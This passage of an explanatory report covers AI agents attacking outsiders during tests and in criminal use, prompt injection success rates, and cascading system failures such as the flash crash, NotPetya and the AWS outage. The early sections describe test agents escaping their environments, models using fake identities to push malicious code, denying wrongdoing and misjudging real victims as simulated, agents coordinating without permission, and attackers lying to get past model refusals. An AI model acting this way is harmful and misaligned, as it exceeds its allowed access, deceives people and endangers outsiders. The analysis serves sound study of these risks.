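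They also support a harsher explanation, that OpenAI neglected precautions it already knew about. California's lawsuit, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The company's own timeline gives this view considerable support. An OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet in May, staff let the run continue in June, and testing resumed in July before the company understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning, but focused on internal programming work rather than tests like ExploitGym.

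Part of the attack was also familiar. Elastic says existing detection rules already cover the methods the agents used against Hugging Face. But that claim concerns the victim's defences, and Elastic has a commercial interest in making it because it sells security software.

When OpenAI's responders decided on 27 June to let the program carry on, they already knew that the agents were doing things the test did not allow. They had read the alert and investigated it, whereas Knight's staff had missed their warnings. In OpenAI's defence, the agents exploited flaws that even the maker of the server software had not known about, and nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack before. This helps to explain how the agents got out, but it does much less to explain the decision, because the responders could have stopped the run without knowing about the flaws.

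The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. This is unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The developers' filters were off, as they had been at OpenAI, but AISI, unlike OpenAI, had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

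In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and affected, or could have affected, outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's count for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for targets because of coincidental matches in its searches. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied doing anything wrong. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that in several cases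 harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI's agents also began to cooperate without permission. One left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. So the behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's research model or its package server.

Impossible tasks also don't fully explain why agents break the rules. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still broke them. Even if OpenAI removed every unsolvable task from its tests, agents might still go outside the test environment.

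AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI had. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it had ended all the runs. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and the institute admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch a test in progress. It also says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

### Replaying the attack

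It was unclear at first whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, the agent judged that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably real, but it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, ran models through it and also asked them directly about its scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that the model continued its attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that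 the targets were real and unconnected to the test.

If Mythos 5 had only been confused, that information should have stopped it. However, the replay really was a simulation, and a model that suspects this has some reason to doubt what it reads. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. A model that can always find a bad argument that its victims are not real may also find one outside a test.

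Anthropic ran its own replays. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs that started from a particular point in the original transcript, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. These results are useful for comparing the models, but 83% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in tests, because each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. The nine runs out of 43 are a better guide to how often attacks happened in this exercise.

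Newer models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is improved training or greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the cause, the improvement might disappear when the models believe nobody is testing them.

### Cases at Anthropic and Meta

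Anthropic had disclosed cases of its own on 30 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were again running without cybersecurity filters, but in these cases they had internet access by mistake, because an outside organisation had set up the test environment incorrectly.

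Anthropic later identified two problems that recurred across its incidents. One was "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The case that worried the company most again involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most software written in Python. Such a package could affect anyone who installed it, including people who knew nothing about the test.

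Kumari also lists an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

Agents reached other organisations' systems in tests by OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, whether internet access was blocked, deliberately open or open by mistake. All three organisations had also switched off filters that protect the public versions of these models, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

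## How people use autonomous programs to attack others

Unlike OpenAI and AISI, many people want a program that will attack outsiders. An attacker can direct their own program, which makes them its operator, or hijack a program that someone else trusts and use the access its real operator gave it.

Neither way requires AI. The Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017 spread from computer to computer with nobody steering them. But those programs could only do what their programmers had written in advance, whereas an AI agent can examine a network its user has never seen and choose what to try next.

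### Directing a program of one's own

An attacker who uses an autonomous program supplies a target, a goal and access to a capable model, usually through an account with an AI company. The large companies train their models to refuse such work, so the attacker also has to mislead the model or keep asking until it complies. The program then works faster than a person, handles several targets at once, applies technical knowledge the attacker may lack, and keeps working through repetitive tasks.

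In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

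People chose the targets and built the system that divided the work among several copies of Claude. They got past Claude's training by misrepresenting the work's purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as examining networks and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second.

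The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures effort rather than importance. Choosing whom to attack takes little time, but the rest of the campaign depends on it. The group also decided for itself when to move from studying a network to attacking it and which data to take.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database similarly reported, wrongly, that recovery was impossible. In this case, Claude's errors helped the victims because the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

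Anthropic eventually noticed the group because it was so active. It spent ten days investigating the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic could only see what the group did with Claude, so the full campaign may have been larger.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the campaign and published its findings in February and April.

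Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' login details and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million cannot be a count of living people. The attackers also took 15.5 million vehicle registrations, with names and addresses.

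Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* recounts press reports that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. A refusal of this kind delays a persistent attacker but does little else. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, but the attacker had already taken the data.

Sources disagree on several details. Claims Journal describes a single hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI said that its tools had refused the requests. But the security company Dragos, which analysed part of the material, found that GPT models had processed data from the break-ins. Both could be true if the models refused some requests and carried out others. Mexican public bodies gave conflicting statements about the extent of the breach, so the totals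 come mainly from Gambit's analysis.

### The water utility in Monterrey

The same campaign also hit the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, to examine this intrusion. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026. Utilities try to keep office networks separate from the control systems that run their equipment, so that a break-in that threatens office data does not also put the water supply at risk.

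Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who showed no real knowledge of industrial control systems and no earlier interest in attacking one. The attacker had told Claude to gather information about the office network. Claude found a server linked to the control systems, recognised what it was, and rated it a valuable target. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

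People picked every target in the espionage campaign, but here the program found one that its user did not know about. An attacker looking only for data to steal could therefore end up threatening a city's water, though an ordinary login stopped this attempt.

Dragos reviewed more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The methods were well known and publicly documented, but the attacker produced and revised tools in hours instead of the usual days or weeks. A utility now has less time to notice a breach of its office network before someone tries to get into its control systems.

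### Automated fraud

Fraudsters can often take money from ordinary people without breaking into a computer. Their main constraint is time, because someone has to talk to each victim until the victim trusts them enough to pay. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of the largest investment scams and force trafficked people to hold these conversations. A chatbot can take over part of that work and hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently.

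The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). These made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $30 million | 1.0% |
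| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | 3.5% |

The romance category includes calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. These calls cost victims more than $5 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

The $893 million covers losses from every complaint that mentions AI, whether a chatbot ran the whole conversation or a person made a fake celebrity video and posted it by hand. The share lost to programs acting on their own is unknown, and many of the victims might also have lost their money to a fraud without AI. Total losses to AI-assisted fraud are probably higher than $893 million, because the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved, and some people never report a fraud.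 The center did not record AI as a category in the two previous years, so its data cannot show a trend.

Fraudsters who automate their scams still have to transfer the victim's money, and someone can intervene at that point. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

### Hijacking a program that someone else trusts

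In the second route, usually called indirect prompt injection, the attacker may only need to put text where an agent will read it. The agent supplies everything else the attack needs, including its permissions, its saved logins and the trust of the people who use it.

Prompt injection works because, as Shapira and colleagues pointed out, a language model cannot reliably tell orders from other text. If an email contains the sentence "forward this to the whole company", an ordinary mail program only displays it, but an AI agent may obey it. Developers can train a model to judge better which text to obey, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model obeys it.

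Agents that browse the web are especially exposed to attack. Anthropic points out that any page, document or advertisement they load could carry instructions that mislead them, and that a misled agent can take many actions, such as filling in forms or downloading files.

A hijacking attempt can fail because the model does not act on the attacker's text or because the agent lacks the permission that the attacker wants to exploit. The attacker also usually cannot see what the agent is doing or which tools it has.

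### A hijacked test system

One successful case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

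The criminal then targeted AI companies and planted instructions in one company's automated testing system. The system handed over the credentials it held, including access keys to several AI providers' models.

From then on, the attacker used the victim's keys to run further attacks against the same company and others. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from the victim's account, which makes the attacker harder to trace. This case combined the two routes, since the attacker used a hijacked program to fund programs under their own direction.

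The attacker used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems.

### How often hijacking works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeeded in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. Each participant could write the text in one place, such as an email or a file, that an agent would read during an ordinary job.

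The agent had to take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no hint of it in its final reply. In one scenario, an assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline.

About 3.2% of the attack attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not much safer. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, which suggests a shared weakness rather than a mistake by one developer.

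Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they may care less about being noticed. A thief who has already moved the money might not mind if the agent mentions it afterwards, and the competition did not count most attacks that left such a trace. The results also do not cover attackers who can adapt over several exchanges with an agent.

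Persistence makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used very strong attacks. If each attempt were independent of the others, the formula for errors over many steps would also give the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
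|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises steeply at first but then lags well behind the formula's prediction, probably because some situations are easy to exploit while others resist even a hundred attempts. After many failures, an attacker may therefore do better to look for another agent than to keep trying the same one.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on it had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a web browser.

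A model that resists the attack in all 129 scenarios may still be vulnerable. If each scenario were a single independent trial, a model that failed 2% of the time would still get through all 129 about 7% of the time. Attackers also adapt to whatever defence is in use, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve the problem. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, an attacker whose page was read by 10,000 agents would hijack about ten of them. Operators therefore still have good reason to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

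### How much AI adds to what attackers could already do

Security companies often say that AI helps attackers do familiar things faster. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, who wrote that attackers used AI throughout 2025 to "accelerate and optimize their existing techniques". Dragos found that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and it had not seen anyone use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. It says some public discussion has amplified fear and hype.

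Anthropic considers the change much larger, arguing in its September 2026 report that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-sponsored groups from individuals. It cites a single French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations in the spring of 2026. The activist got into at least 14 of them and built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. In another case, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates used AI to search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

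The two sides agree on more than these descriptions suggest. Anthropic also says that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI has made attacks cheaper. A newly discovered flaw can still be of a familiar kind. The two sides disagree about how much the lower cost matters, which depends on what was holding attackers back before. AI has changed little so far if attackers lacked new methods, but if they lacked skilled people, cheaper labour should bring more attacks, including on small organisations that used to be too much trouble for the money.

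The recent cases fit the second explanation better. The activist handled dozens of targets alone, and the Monterrey attacker got specialist knowledge from the model. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI to carry out an attack, rather than for their technical skill.

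However, nobody has measured how much the same people would have achieved without AI. Anthropic judges the difference by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. It also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not evidence of what a typical attacker gains. Commercial interests may also affect these accounts, since an AI developer may benefit when its models look powerful, and security companies sell protection against the threats they describe.

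More activity does not always mean more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found, so the most autonomous attacks are not necessarily the worst.

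The attacks criminals have managed so far with weaker or more restricted models are also a poor guide to what they could do with the strongest ones. None of the hacking cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed how far agents can get without the usual filters.

### Whether defenders gain as much

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that companies should keep developing models that attackers can use in this way because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the large amount of data from the campaign. That example gives some support to a reasonable argument, but Anthropic offered no measurement of whether defenders gain more than attackers.

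Attackers and defenders may have the same tools but be unable to use them equally well. Safety filters delayed Hugging Face's own investigators, for example, whereas attackers lie to get past such filters or steal someone else's access.

Speed can also favour the attacker. One group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to check whether security products detected its malware and to change the malware when they did. Each detection used to give defenders some time, because attackers had to rebuild their tools by hand. Anthropic says capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond. For organisations like the Monterrey utility, Dragos recommends monitoring inside the control network as well as basic protection at its edge, but someone has to pay for that and watch the results.

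Developers can try to help defenders by giving them wider access than the public gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. This could give defenders an advantage, but only while the public version's safeguards work and attackers don't control accounts with wider access. The criminal who hijacked the AI company's test system was already trying to access a model that the public could not use.

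## How one failure spreads through connected systems

The criminal who hijacked an AI company's test system then used its keys against other companies. Faults and attacks can also spread without anyone directing them, because the programs, computers and companies in a connected sector depend on one another. This happens in three main ways: programs can trigger one another through their outputs, a program can copy itself to other computers, or a supplier can fail and take down the services that rely on it.

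### Why some accidents are "normal"

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying large accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1999), he traces them to two properties of a system. The first is complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the staff cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that systems are so closely linked that a fault in one quickly reaches others, before anyone can step in.

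A post office is loosely coupled. If a sorting machine breaks, letters pile up and staff can sort them by hand. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand every second. When a power line fails, its load shifts at once to neighbouring lines and may overload them.

Perrow argues that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine into a major accident, however careful the staff are. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they can still be rare. He also doubts the usual remedy of adding alarms and safeguards, since each one makes the system more complex and may create a new kind of accident.

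The main objection to Perrow's theory is that some complex, fast-moving organisations have excellent safety records. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control credit these records to constant training and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. Some safety engineers also find Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can loosen the coupling. Perrow accepts that this happened in air traffic control. The theory also doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so even a long safe period can't refute it. It is more useful for finding places where people would have no time to react.

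### A simple model of spread

How far a fault travels depends on how many further systems each affected system reaches. Call the average number R. The first system reaches R others, each of those reaches R more, and so on. After *n* rounds, the average total, including the first system, is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1)

The short form on the right works for any R except 1. If R is exactly 1, each round adds one system.

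| R | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 32 | 225 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 171 | 9,974 |

If R is 0.9, the average total never passes 10, but if R is 1.5, it reaches 171 after ten rounds and keeps growing. An imperfect defence can therefore contain the spread. Blocking 40% of the transmissions cuts R from 1.5 to 0.9, which lowers the average total after ten rounds to about 7.

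The model assumes an endless supply of unaffected systems, whereas a real fault runs out of new ones to reach. It ignores repairs and doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be a month or a millisecond. It also gives only an average. If the number of others that each affected system reaches varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution, the usual statistical assumption, about 42% of faults die out by themselves even when R is 1.5.

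The average also hides how unevenly systems are connected. Suppose that 99 of every 100 systems pass a fault to no others, while the remaining one, such as a large supplier, passes it to 150. R is still 1.5, but almost every fault stays where it began, and the rare exception hits 150 systems in a single round.

### Programs that react to each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and ended the day down 348.

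The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report that September. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), worries about European debt had already pushed prices down and driven many buyers away. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

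The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Their trades raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster, creating a loop. In one period of about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program finished selling in 20 minutes, although the same fund company had once taken over five hours to sell as many contracts.

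The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

But many individual shares went on falling. The sudden drop set off automatic pauses in many trading firms' programs at once. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, but not the trades of investors who had sold at half the earlier price.

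Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the business. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that linked each trade to an account. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last good offers ahead of slower traders as prices fell.

In 2015 US authorities also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of "spoofing", which means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept. If Sarao's orders helped cause the crash, it was partly the result of abuse. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, consider it highly unlikely that they did. They examined E-mini orders to the millisecond, including those that never led to a trade, and found that orders as far from the market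 price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. Their data fit the regulators' original explanation. A judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention after he cooperated extensively with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The large sale is the better-supported trigger, though nobody can rerun the day to check, and the trading firms' code is private. But the sale can't be the whole explanation. Nautilus points out that firms like the one behind it may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. This sale did damage because the market was nervous and full of programs that reacted to each other, which is the kind of accident Perrow describes.

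### Programs that copy themselves

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then linked more than 60,000 computers, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). *The Morris Worm* (FBI) estimates that the worm hit about 6,000 of them within 24 hours.

Morris had tried to keep the worm from overloading computers. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and skipped those that reported one. But Morris worried that administrators would program their computers to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

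Morris's worm copied itself onto computers that were already infected one time in seven, which was far too often. If every computer in reach already holds a copy, the number of infected computers can't grow, but each copy still produces a new one for every seven attempts it makes. After 14 attempts each, 1,000 copies become about 3,000, not counting any made by the new copies. Computers slowed severely under the load. The worm did not delete files, and nearly all the disruption came from this one design choice, but a court later convicted Morris anyway.

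The NotPetya malware, released in June 2017, was meant to destroy data. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program that many companies used. Once inside a company, it spread through the network and made the computers' data unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back.

NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, where it hit banks, ministries and hospitals. But companies with an office in Ukraine often had worldwide internal networks with few barriers between branches. The malware shut down port terminals run by the Danish shipping company Maersk and disrupted production at the American drugmaker Merck, whose insurers later disputed whether they had to pay. It even reached companies in Russia. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

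Maersk kept roughly 150 copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, so if one server failed, another could take over. But the copies were all on the same network, and the NotPetya worm spread through it and wiped every copy except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. PocketOS lost its backups for much the same reason, since the agent's command could reach them too.

### Many services that depend on one supplier

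A supplier's fault can reach thousands of organisations without passing from one to another. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and automatically receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that made computers crash and stopped them from restarting properly. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

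Fortune (2024) reported that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston cancelled all scheduled non-urgent operations and appointments. The laboratory company Labcorp could not deliver some test results on time, which could delay treatment at hospitals whose own computers were working. Emergency rooms mostly stayed open.

A study in the medical journal JAMA Network Open later tried to measure the disruption by probing hospitals' online services from outside. It found disruption at 759 or more US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 served research. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software, which is a fair criticism because some services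 fail on any given day. But the method could also miss systems not visible from the internet, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The study did not measure harm to patients.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 began with a collision between two automated processes. AWS rents out computing power and storage, and one of its services is a database called DynamoDB. Other programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how one program regularly drew up a plan of current addresses, and three identical programs entered the plans in the address book. AWS ran three so that the work could continue if one failed. On the night of 19 October, in its Northern Virginia region, two of them got in each other's way:

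1. The first program checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, began to enter it, and ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second program entered a much newer plan and started to delete outdated ones.
3. The first program, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second program deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left the database's entry in the address book empty.

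None of the three programs could repair the entry. Engineers found the fault within an hour and restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the failure. But the disruption lasted about twelve more hours.

The program that manages AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB, so it lost regular contact with them during the outage. When the database returned, the program tried to reconnect to a huge number of servers. This took so long that the attempts expired before finishing, and the program put them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

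Then a backlog of network settings built up, so new virtual servers started without working connections. An automatic health check sometimes flagged healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which reduced capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal.

This is strong evidence for Perrow's view of safeguards, since AWS had added both the spare programs and the health check to make the service more reliable. But it doesn't show that safeguards do more harm than good, because companies rarely publish reports when a spare program takes over successfully.

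ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was unusable for hours. Users of these apps had no contract with AWS, and many probably didn't know that the apps depended on its Northern Virginia region. Five of the six major failures that AWS lists between November 2020 and October 2025 were in that region.

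### What limits the spread and what it costs

A supplier can release an update in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected devices and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised staged releases. Staging delays protection, though, so with security software, computers later in the queue remain exposed to the threat the update addresses. It also works only if the fault shows up early and someone is looking for it. Knight Capital installed its new code in stages, but the fault stayed hidden until the code went into use.

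An automatic halt stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit. In June 2010, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause began only after a trade had crossed the limit, so a single mistaken trade could trigger one. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, which started in 2013 and blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

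Regulators also lowered the limits for halting the whole market, because the flash crash had not reached the old ones:

| Fall in the S&P 500 in one day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Trading halts can make a fall in prices worse. If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "magnet effect" and finds support for it in a mathematical model and in market data.

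China introduced market-wide trading halts at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, a 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move ended it for the day. The halts closed the markets twice in the first week, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the halt system. Fortune (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman saying the negative effect had outweighed the positive one. Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. Researchers disagree about whether a magnet effect was to blame.

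On 24 August 2015, the US price bands set off 1,278 trading halts. More than 80% involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like ordinary stock, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. People in the industry agreed that the rules needed to change but did not agree on how.

The benefit of the five-second pause in 2010 is also uncertain. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using short pauses more often, with a coordinated reopening so that buyers and sellers return together. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of share trades arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. The pause could still have been necessary,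 even if it was not enough by itself.

Separating the parts of a network keeps a fault inside one of them, and could have saved much of Maersk's system. But a barrier that blocks a worm can also block useful messages. In 1988 many administrators disconnected their computers to escape the Morris worm. According to Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, this also cut off their main means of communication, which slowed the recovery.

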